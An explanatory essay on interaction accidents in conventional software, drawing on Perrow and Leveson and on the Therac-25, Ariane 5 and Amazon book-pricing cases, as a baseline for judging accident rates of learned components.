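# Interaction accidents in conventional software as a baseline for judging learned components

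## What is an interaction accident, and why does the comparison need a baseline?

An interaction accident is harm that arises when parts of a system affect one another in a way its designers did not foresee, rather than simply from one part breaking. Researchers first studied such accidents in nuclear plants, chemical works and ships, but software has a long record of them too. Software written as explicit rules, as most software is, played a part in the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket and the online listing of a book for $23.7 million.

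A growing share of software, such as neural networks that read X-rays, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a programmer's rule for each case. Several writers on AI safety argue that putting such networks into larger systems will make interaction accidents more common. They may be right, but showing this requires a comparison with conventional software, and the argument usually covers only systems with learned components.

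### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow took up the subject after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on his own theory, attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

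Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains accidents of this sort by two properties of systems. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. A reader's page-numbered extracts from the 1999 edition, posted as *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), include the case of a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The wreck cut the hull where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, turned to vapour and exploded. Nobody had designed a link between the oil tank and the engine room, which happened to be close together.

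In a tightly coupled system, one part's behaviour quickly forces changes in others, with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow's signs of tight coupling include steps that cannot be delayed, a fixed order of steps, only one way to reach the goal, and no backups except those designed in beforehand.

A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but anyone can understand what it will do if it fails. A university is full of odd interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants rank high on both properties. That combination worried Perrow most, because complexity produces surprises and tight coupling leaves people too little time to work out what is happening.

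A component-failure accident, by contrast, is harm that follows from one or more parts failing in a sequence that designers could anticipate. Because several parts may fail, the number of failures does not distinguish it from an interaction accident. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, distinguishes the two only by whether the system's designers anticipated the interaction between the failures.

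### Accidents in which nothing fails

Perrow's accidents start from small failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, dropped that requirement, and her version is more useful for software. Her example in *Engineering a Safer World* is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for those legs. The onboard software treated such signals as evidence of touchdown, because its engineers had been told to interpret them that way. So it shut off the descent engines while the craft was still in the air.

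Leveson defines a failure as a component not performing its intended function, as set by its requirements. By this definition, nothing on the lander failed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had missed an interaction between them. The definition also implies, oddly, that no behaviour can count as a failure where nobody has stated or assumed any requirement, and Leveson accepts this.

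Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in a footnote to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on accidents that result from failures, while parts in working order can also combine unsafely. The term "interaction accident" covers both kinds. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Leveson's point to AI and argues that discussions of AI systems routinely fail to distinguish a component's behaviour from the system's.

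Perrow moved towards this view when he turned to computers. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, a rough draft article, Perrow (2008) argues that for most systems, specification errors do much more damage than faulty code. A specification states what a component must do for each input it may receive. In one of his examples, an American soldier in Afghanistan had entered the coordinates for an air strike into a handheld GPS unit. The unit displayed a low-battery warning, so he changed the battery and then pressed fire. The battery change had reset the coordinates to his own position. It is sensible for a GPS receiver to start up at its current position, and the fire button was meant to send the stored coordinates. Perrow adds that the people who wrote the specification presumably never imagined the two happening in that order.

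### How rare Perrow thought they were

Perrow called some accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, not because they are frequent. He compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. In the extracts, he calls system accidents (his other name for normal accidents) "uncommon, even rare", and in the encyclopedia entry he contrasts them with "vastly more frequent" component-failure accidents. He wrote that even inside a complex system, most interactions are planned and visible, and few are complex.

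Perrow did not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as interaction accidents, because designers, managers or workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) excluded Fukushima for the same reason.

He was less alarmed about software than his reputation suggests. In the 2008 draft, he observed that software fails all the time and had not yet caused a major catastrophe, though he thought a failure that killed a thousand people might be only five or ten years off. When many computers mishandled the date change in 2000, he remarked that the failures had stayed isolated and that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

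Perrow sounded more alarmed in his early work. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. He did not say how many of these were normal accidents in his sense of the term, so we can't use the figures to calculate a rate of normal accidents.

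Normal accident theory may be unable to supply a baseline. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* observes that no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future normal accident, and that an analyst can draw the system's boundary so that a given event does or does not count as one. Engineers can still use such a theory to identify which designs to worry about, but not to estimate how many accidents to expect per million uses. Comparing two kinds of software requires that number, with the boundary drawn in the same place for both.

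### Specified is not the same as deterministic

A conventional component follows explicit rules that programmers wrote, while a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The usual example of a learned component is a neural network, a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula's outputs match a set of examples well enough.

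A network whose weights no longer change does fixed arithmetic, so people are mistaken when they describe this as a difference between predictable programs and unpredictable networks. For example, a unit that multiplies its two inputs by 0.8 and −0.3 and adds the results always returns 0.2 when given 1 and 2. A network with a billion weights does the same kind of arithmetic many more times, with some simple steps in between. Some networks do vary from run to run, because their designers add random sampling to the output or because parallel processors add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Ordinary programs can vary too, for instance when two tasks compete for the same memory and either may reach it first.

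Conventional software and learned components differ in how their correct behavior is specified. For a program that calculates income tax, the tax code states what someone owes, even on an income that nobody has entered yet. The developers of a network that finds pedestrians in camera images have only labelled pictures and a target score. No document states which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, and if one existed, there would have been little reason to train a network.

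This contrast is a matter of degree. Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, the published version of the earlier draft, judged it "nearly impossible" to specify all the interactions and uses of very large conventional systems. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification and still wrecked the spacecraft. Conversely, developers can specify parts of what a learned component does, such as the range its output must stay within.

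Leveson's definition of failure is hard to apply to learned components. Suppose the only written requirement for a pedestrian detector is that it find 99 per cent of pedestrians. One day it misses one, and the braking software, having received no alert, does not brake. The detector failed if we judge it by what was in the picture, but under the written requirement it performed as specified and the crash came from two working parts. An analyst could raise or lower the count of interaction accidents for learned components just by switching between these readings. Perrow's test of foresight settles the simple cases. A team that accepts a 1 per cent miss rate knows that misses will happen, so a crash that follows directly from one counts as a component failure. The test helps less when a miss does harm only in combination with something else. Whatever rule the analyst adopts must also be applied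 to conventional software.

### The argument and its missing premise

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, state the worry directly: more complex AI components with a broader role make a system harder to comprehend, and normal accidents increase. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a related argument by Maas (2018), who held that AI systems, narrow applications included, are prone to normal accidents. His reasons were their complexity, their opaqueness, the speed at which they interact, the competing objectives of their designers and the race between developers. Boiled down, the argument runs:

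1. Learned components interact with the rest of a system in ways that its designers do not anticipate.
2. Unanticipated interactions cause accidents.
3. Therefore, learned components make systems more accident-prone.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, at least in the sense people intend. The premises remain true if "learned components" is replaced with "conventional components", as the Mars Polar Lander shows, so the same reasoning would prove that conventional software also makes systems more accident-prone. Perhaps both kinds of software do, compared with no software at all. A conclusion about learning in particular needs the further premise that learned components cause harmful unanticipated interactions more often than whatever they replace.

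Most of Maas's list gives that premise little support. A bank that runs only hand-written trading programs can still have great speed, conflicting objectives and a race with its competitors, and complexity is common to both kinds of software. Opaqueness is more promising, because a programmer can read a rule but cannot simply read a table of weights. Even so, the general worry is older than its application to neural networks. Leveson had already argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that new technology, including conventional digital systems, was changing how accidents come about.

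Williams and Yampolskiy do offer one comparison between a new technology and the one it replaced. When engineers moved from fixed controllers to adaptive ones, which adjust their own coefficients as they run, they met a fault that the fixed controllers didn't have, which they named bursting. An adaptive controller would work steadily for a long time, break into oscillation, and settle down again. During the steady period, its inputs varied too little to determine the coefficients, which drifted. The oscillation then supplied enough variation to correct them. This doesn't show that accidents rose overall, since adaptive controllers may have removed other problems. Adaptive controllers also change their coefficients during operation, unlike learned components whose weights stay fixed after training.

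### Baseline and marginal increase

Perrow noticed a similar gap in accident investigation. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, he wrote, they blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. A list of accidents involving neural networks has the same problem, because it leaves out both the networks that ran without harm and the accidents that a conventional program would have had in the same role.

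Dulac and colleagues recommend comparing accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. Their example is the aircraft carrier, which other researchers had presented as a model of reliability, although carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which one counts accidents. Exposure may be measured in treatments, launches, trades or hours.

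The baseline is the rate of interaction accidents when conventional software does the job. The marginal increase is then

marginal increase = rate with the learned component − baseline,

for the same job, the same coupling and the same amount of use. Where the data allow only a ratio, the first rate divided by the second has to serve. The condition about coupling is easy to forget. If a firm swaps a rule-based trading program for a learned one, and in the same month stops having a person approve large orders, accidents may rise because the approver has gone, while the network gets the blame.

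Conventional software is not always the realistic alternative. Explicit rules never worked well for recognising faces, so there the choice lies between a network and a person, or between a network and leaving the job undone. Some invented figures show how far the answer can move. Suppose a learned component takes part in 12 interaction accidents per million uses:

| Alternative | Its accidents per million uses | Learned component minus alternative |
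|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 9 | +3 |
| A person | 20 | −8 |
| No automation, job left undone | 0 | +12 |

Only the first row gives the marginal increase, and real data could reverse its sign. The last row makes leaving the component out look better than it is, because this removes the interactions but lets the harm the component was meant to prevent continue. Perrow still took that option seriously and wanted society to abandon some systems altogether. Dulac and colleagues answer that he was too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered and simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Design also affects the comparison here, since setting a learned component in a careless design against a conventional one in a careful design mostly measures the difference in care.

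The comparison covers components that only return an output when called. A system that pursues a task on its own chooses its next action and which other parts it touches, so coupling and exposure change as it runs and an analyst cannot hold them fixed. Williams and Yampolskiy attribute more "complexity and autonomy" to AI than to earlier software. Because the components compared here act only when called, the comparison should test the claim about complexity.

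## What went wrong in Therac-25, Ariane 5 and the $23.7 million book?

The Therac-25, the first Ariane 5 and the $23.7 million book differ in how much a faulty part contributed to the accident. A useful test is whether the accident would still have happened if every part had met its own specification. If so, repairing parts could not have prevented it. Applying the test requires details that short retellings tend to omit when they reduce each case to a single bug.

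### The Therac-25 and the machine before it

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company. Hospitals installed only eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

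The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam and the electrons went straight into the patient. For deeper ones, the machine put a target in the beam to turn the electrons into X-rays, followed by a cone-shaped "flattener" to even out the X-ray beam. The flattener absorbs most of what hits it, so X-ray mode needs about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode. The main danger of having both modes is that the machine might fire the X-ray current without the target and flattener in place.

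On the Therac-25, all these accessories sat on a turntable. Software turned it to the right position and checked that it had reached it. A third position, called "field-light", put a mirror in the beam's path so that an ordinary light could show the operator where the beam would land. The beam was never supposed to be on in this position.

The earlier Therac-20 also had both modes. AECL and a French company, CGR, had built it by adding a computer, for convenience, to a machine that already worked without one. The Therac-20 kept that machine's independent circuits for monitoring the beam and its mechanical interlocks, which block the beam unless the equipment is in a safe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware protection. A single programmer developed the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the software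 of the still older Therac-6, and AECL borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for electron mode.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It nevertheless put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

### An edit within eight seconds

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was setting up a man's ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical treatment is about 200.) She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She was experienced and quickly moved the cursor up, corrected the entry, and pressed return several times to keep the others. The screen displayed "beam ready", so she turned the beam on.

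The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and classified the stop as a treatment pause, the milder of its two kinds, which the operator could clear by pressing one key. The display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested. She was used to these pauses, which had never hurt anyone, and she pressed the key.

The first burst felt to the patient like hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit him. Neither the treatment room's video link nor its intercom was working that day. Later simulations indicated an overdose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

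AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly said that the machine could not deliver an overdose. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 on purpose. They found that she had to type the correction quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained this.

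The software ran several tasks side by side. They communicated through shared variables, and nothing made sure that one task had finished with a variable before another changed it. Programmers call the resulting fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which task gets there first. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the steps from AECL's own description:

1. The keyboard task stored the chosen mode and energy in a variable two bytes long. One task used the first byte to position the turntable. The data-entry task used the second byte to look up the settings for the beam.
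2. After loading the X-ray settings, the data-entry task began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine ran once for each magnet and was supposed to watch for edits. It watched only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its own first run. During all the later runs, it ignored edits.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line of the screen within the eight seconds. The turntable task used the new value. The data-entry task kept the old one.
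5. Another variable recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line, and the program treated this as proof that the operator had finished. In fact it recorded only that the cursor had been there at some point. The program moved on towards treatment.

The screen and the turntable were now set for electrons, but the beam was still set for X-rays. The software appears not to have checked for such a mismatch. The machine's dose sensors could have revealed the problem, but the beam was so intense that it saturated them. Saturated sensors gave low readings, so the operator saw an underdose.

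The software handled edits properly if they were made after the eight seconds, so a slower typist would never have triggered the fault. Before AECL installed the first unit, operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. AECL let them copy values by pressing return instead of retyping them, which also made quick editing easier.

### A one-byte counter

The accident at Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987 had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

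While the machine waited for an operator to finish, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another task checked the position of the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass.

The operator gave the command just as the variable rolled over to zero, so the check did not run, and the beam came on at full energy with a mirror in its path instead of the target. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications related to the overdose. To fix the fault, AECL made the routine set the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding one each time.

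Both Therac-25 faults needed an operator to act within a very narrow window, and the machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concluded that more hours of the same use would probably not have revealed either fault.

The causes of the other three accidents remain uncertain. After the overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused this overdose too. AECL changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff took that figure as a reason not to suspect the machine. They suspected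 her heating pad instead and X-rayed it to compare the pattern of its wires with the burn.

### The same fault behind interlocks

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. Borger worked out that beginners edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses by triggering the same bug that had killed two people in Tyler.

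On the Therac-20, the same bug was a nuisance. Protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the university only had some blown fuses. The Therac-25 lacked those circuits. The comparison resembles a controlled experiment, although the machines also differed in other ways. Someone who examined only the code would have found the bug in both machines and could not have told which one was dangerous.

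The FDA came to a similar view after the Yakima accident. In February 1987, one of its directors wrote that, given the history, he was not convinced there were no further software glitches that could cause serious injury. AECL had to do more than fix the two known bugs. Its final plan added a hardware circuit that shut the beam down after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. An independent consultant had recommended such a sensor after the Hamilton accident, more than a year earlier.

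### Ariane 5: a function nobody needed

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996. It veered off course less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. No one was hurt, but the loss came to about 1.9 billion francs, or $370 million, according to Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The primary account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The board had both guidance units from the wreckage and could read their memories.

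These units, called inertial reference systems, used gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate the rocket's orientation and speed. A main computer used the results to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a spare. Their design, particularly the software, was nearly the same as on Ariane 4.

Before launch, a unit has to align itself by finding which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so it is meaningless in flight. On Ariane 4, it still ran for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, so that if controllers stopped the countdown in its last few seconds, they could restart without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need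 the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, and the board presumed that they did not want to change software that worked.

The alignment calculation produced a number called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value never came near the limit while the function was running. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number became too big to convert, and the processor raised an error.

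Flight mode began 3 seconds before the zero point of the sequence, so the alignment function was due to switch itself off 47 seconds after that point. The useless calculation had only about ten seconds left to run when it failed.

The engineers had considered errors of this sort. They found seven variables that might cause one and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80 per cent and partly because they believed those values were either physically limited or had a wide safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief.

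### How the error destroyed the rocket

An error in a calculation that no longer served any purpose disabled the unit because the specification required it to report any such error, save a record of it and shut down its processor. A unit that shuts down in flight is useless from then on because it can't easily work out its orientation again.

The spare unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The main computer was designed to switch to the spare if the active unit failed, but the spare had already stopped. The active unit had sent out a diagnostic pattern of bits, which the main computer read as flight data. It calculated a large correction for a deviation that had never happened and swung the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the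 boosters away. The self-destruct system then destroyed the rocket, as it was designed to do.

Shutting down was a reasonable response to random hardware failures, the kind the designers had in mind. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of dealing only with such failures. If each unit had a one in a thousand chance of breaking at random during a flight (an invented figure), and the failures were independent, the chance of both breaking would be one in a million, so it makes sense to retire a suspect unit and rely on the other. But two identical units that receive the same inputs will hit a design error together, so the chance of losing both is the same as the chance of losing one.

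The board concluded that a ground test feeding a unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the problem. The supplier did not run such a test, mainly because the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The full flight simulations did use the trajectory, but since a decision in 1992 they had used software models in place of the real units. The board accepted that the reasons for that decision were technically valid, including that the test equipment could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software. However, the board still judged that a less accurate test with the real units would have been better.

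### Whose error was it?

The board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, rejected this within months. He argued that the conversion procedure was correct and correctly implemented, but that the programmers lacked the range of values it would have to handle. That range depends on how fast the rocket flies, which a programmer can't guess. He added that if the engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same small space for the result, the rocket would still have been lost, and the board would presumably have called it a hardware design error. In his view, the mistakes were in system engineering, the work of turning the needs of a whole rocket into complete specifications for its parts.

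*Put it in the contract* calls the accident a "reuse specification error" and criticises the lack of a precise specification attached to the reused module. It proposes writing a module's assumptions into the code as explicit conditions. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* finds insufficient evidence that this would have saved the flight. An explicit condition helps only if someone compares it with the new trajectory or runs a test in which the trajectory violates it.

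These disagreements are mostly about who was responsible for getting the specification right. Nobody involved claims that the unit violated its specification when it shut down. The board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

Le Lann also criticised the main computer for having no separate way to handle error messages, though he conceded that fixing this would not have saved the flight. With both units shut down, the rocket had no guidance. The corrections listed in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) covered more than the conversion. They included turning the alignment function off after lift-off, keeping the processor running when it detected a fault, and testing the units' electronics with real trajectories.

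### The book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, writes that he first took the price for a joke and then began checking the page obsessively.

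Eisen soon noticed that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath seems to have wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin, while bordeebook's rule ensured that its copy was always more expensive. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered it, so its price had to cover that purchase. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings than most sellers and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted.

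The arithmetic takes one line. Over a full cycle, bordeebook's price is multiplied by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

so it rises by almost 27 per cent a day. After *n* cycles, it is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*. On the day the lab found the listing, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Applying the two rules from there gives:

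| Cycles completed | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 5 | $5,680,526 | $7,217,614 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The calculation gives a figure about $41 higher, as expected from factors rounded to a few decimal places. The calculation also matches the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded on the second day. The two rules explain essentially the whole rise, so there is no need to assume that anything malfunctioned.

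The price grows without limit if the product of the two factors is above 1, however small the excess, and stays the same if the product is exactly 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983 to undercut each other, the product would have been about 0.9966 and the price would have fallen towards zero. Neither seller could have predicted the outcome from its own rule. Bordeebook's factor of 1.270589 is harmless against a rival with a fixed price, because bordeebook then raises its price once and stops.

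A price cap in either program would have stopped the escalation. If profnath's software had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have settled at $254.12. Eisen remarked that the algorithms had no "sanity check". The prices may have climbed unchecked for weeks, since a loop that started at about $135 and ran once a day would have taken 51 days to reach the peak.

On 19 April, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, higher by the same factor as before. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April, so the reset had not stopped it from climbing. The old rules don't produce that value from $134.97, since two cycles give about $217 and three give about $275. Someone may have changed a setting or missed a day.

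### Would it have happened if every part had met its specification?

In the book case, both programs appear to have followed their owners' instructions exactly, every day and to the sixth digit. Eisen inferred the rules from the prices and never saw those instructions, so one seller may have set a maximum that the software ignored, though nothing suggests this. The case also barely qualifies as an accident, since the damage was two copies that nobody would buy. It is a clear example of the mechanism but a poor guide to how much harm the mechanism does.

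Ariane 5 also passes the test. The guidance unit shut down because its specification required it to. The case is more debatable because the unit's real job was arguably to supply guidance throughout the flight, which it didn't do. Le Lann agreed that this was the real requirement and complained that nobody had written it down. As with the pedestrian detector, an analyst who switches between written and unwritten requirements can get either answer, so it is fairer to judge parts by the specifications they had beforehand.

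The Therac-25 is harder to judge, partly because there was so little written specification to compare the code with. In 1986, an FDA reviewer complained of "an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications". Even without documentation, it was clear that the beam settings had to match the mode on the screen and that the turntable check had to run every time. The code violated both requirements. If it had met them, the deaths in Tyler and the second Yakima overdose would not have happened, so on a strict reading the Therac-25 fails the test.

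The strict reading leaves out Chicago, where the editing fault only blew fuses. The Therac-25 is a mixed case, because the code was faulty but AECL's decision to drop the old interlocks violated no specification. It still counts as an interaction accident, because the overdoses in Tyler required both the coding fault and a machine without those interlocks.

The answer also depends on what counts as a part. If each task inside the Therac-25 software is a separate part, the Tyler fault was an interaction between a task that used the operator's correction and one that didn't. If the whole program is one part, the fault was a defect in that part. Leveson and Turner recommend treating software as a single component when designing for safety. Doing the same when classifying accidents has a practical advantage, because a neural network isn't divided into tasks that an investigator could examine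 one by one.

### Leveson's second look

The Therac-25 is probably the best-known software accident, but it isn't typical. In 1993, Leveson and Turner called it "fairly unique" because it involved coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or conditions nobody had planned for. Ariane 5 soon became a good example of this.

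Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) went further in *The Therac-25*, writing that almost all software-related accidents have involved flawed requirements. She gives no count and relies on three decades of investigating accidents and reading reports on them, so her claim is better treated as expert testimony than as a statistic. Perrow thought much the same. If they are right, most accidents involving conventional software are more like the Ariane 5 failure than like those caused by the Therac-25's bugs.

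Her main point is that whether software is safe depends on the system around it, and the Therac-20 is her evidence. She applies this to reuse, where engineers often assume that code with years of trouble-free service is safe to carry over, even though that service was in the old system. Both AECL and the Ariane engineers reused working code from an earlier machine. The Therac-20's interlocks and Ariane 4's gentler trajectory had kept flaws in that code from doing harm.

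Leveson also scorns risk assessments that assign probabilities to software. In every accident she has studied, she writes, a probabilistic assessment had helped convince decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. AECL's figure of one in a hundred billion fits this pattern. She concludes that engineers can't assess how likely a specific software flaw is to lead to a serious loss, and should design for the worst case instead.

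She objects to probabilities that engineers calculate in advance, not to counts of accidents that have already happened, so her argument doesn't rule out a baseline rate for interaction accidents. She uses such a count herself to support her model of good practice, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which doesn't accept predicted probabilities as evidence. She notes that the Navy used to lose a submarine every three years on average, and that in the 54 years since the programme began it has lost none that the programme covered.

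## Why do programs that follow exact rules still interact in unexpected ways?

An exact rule determines what a program does with a given input, but not which inputs other programs will send, in what order they will arrive, or whether the program's own output will come back to it indirectly. Any of these can surprise programmers even when they have written every rule correctly. The problem is limited, though, because most recorded failures needed only one or two unusual conditions at once.

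### Too many combinations to test

In a system with n parts, each part can pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. The number of larger groups grows faster still:

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

A system with ten times as many parts has about a hundred times as many pairs of parts, so even if the testing team also grows tenfold, each tester has about ten times as many pairs to check. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, so the number of pairs is a count of possible unexpected interactions rather than actual ones.

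Each part also has settings, which can combine in too many ways to test. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, which has 10²⁰ combinations of settings. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years, and most budgets allow only a few hundred tests.

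So every large program goes into service with almost all of its combinations untried. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes how, when use of a program jumps, unchanged components that have run for months without trouble suddenly develop errors, perhaps because new customers have account records with an odd mix of values that no earlier customer had.

The number of possible pairs depends only on the number of parts, so if a team replaces one of a hundred conventional parts with a learned one, there are still 4,950 pairs. The learned part would cause more interaction accidents only if it affected more of the other parts than its predecessor did, or if its interactions with them failed more often.

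### Correct features that conflict

Telephone engineers ran into this problem early because computer-controlled exchanges made it easy to keep adding features to the same basic service. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature interaction as any way that features modify or influence one another in determining what the whole system does.

Call waiting and call forwarding are the standard example. Call waiting plays a tone when a second caller rings a busy line, so that the person on the phone can switch between the two callers. One form of call forwarding sends callers to another number when the line is busy. If a customer with both features is on the phone when a second call comes in, call waiting requires the exchange to play a tone, while call forwarding requires it to send the call elsewhere. Both features are correct, so debugging either one won't show which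 should take priority.

Designers have to choose whether call waiting or call forwarding handles a call to a busy line, and companies have chosen differently. Verizon tells customers of one business phone service that a busy line with forwarding will forward the call without applying call waiting. A telephone-system manual, *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting*, gives opposite rules for two types of telephone. When the phone is busy and another call is already waiting, further calls forward to the attendant from an analogue phone, but not from one of the maker's own models with a call-waiting key. Avaya's *Interactions for Precedence Call Waiting* describes a compromise for one version of the feature. The user hears the call-waiting tone, and the call forwards after a timeout. Any other calls that arrive before the timeout forward immediately.

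Zave has a harder case. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is at Carol's desk, then a call to Alice should reach Carol's phone. But if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is Bob's secretary, then Alice's calls will go to the wrong person. The forwarding settings are the same in both situations, so the software has no way to distinguish them.

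*Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) checked eight common telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling and emergency calls. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had specified interactions, for a total of 37 interactions. That is a very high proportion, but all eight features act on the same phone calls through the same few signals. Engineers had already found these interactions and written rules for them, so the figures measure how much work they had to do, not how often anything failed.

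Some of that work didn't help the people using the phone. In Griffeth's household, someone would hang up on voice mail too briefly, and the exchange would treat this as the signal to put voice mail on hold. After the next call ended, the phone would ring, and whoever answered would hear the voice mail menu.

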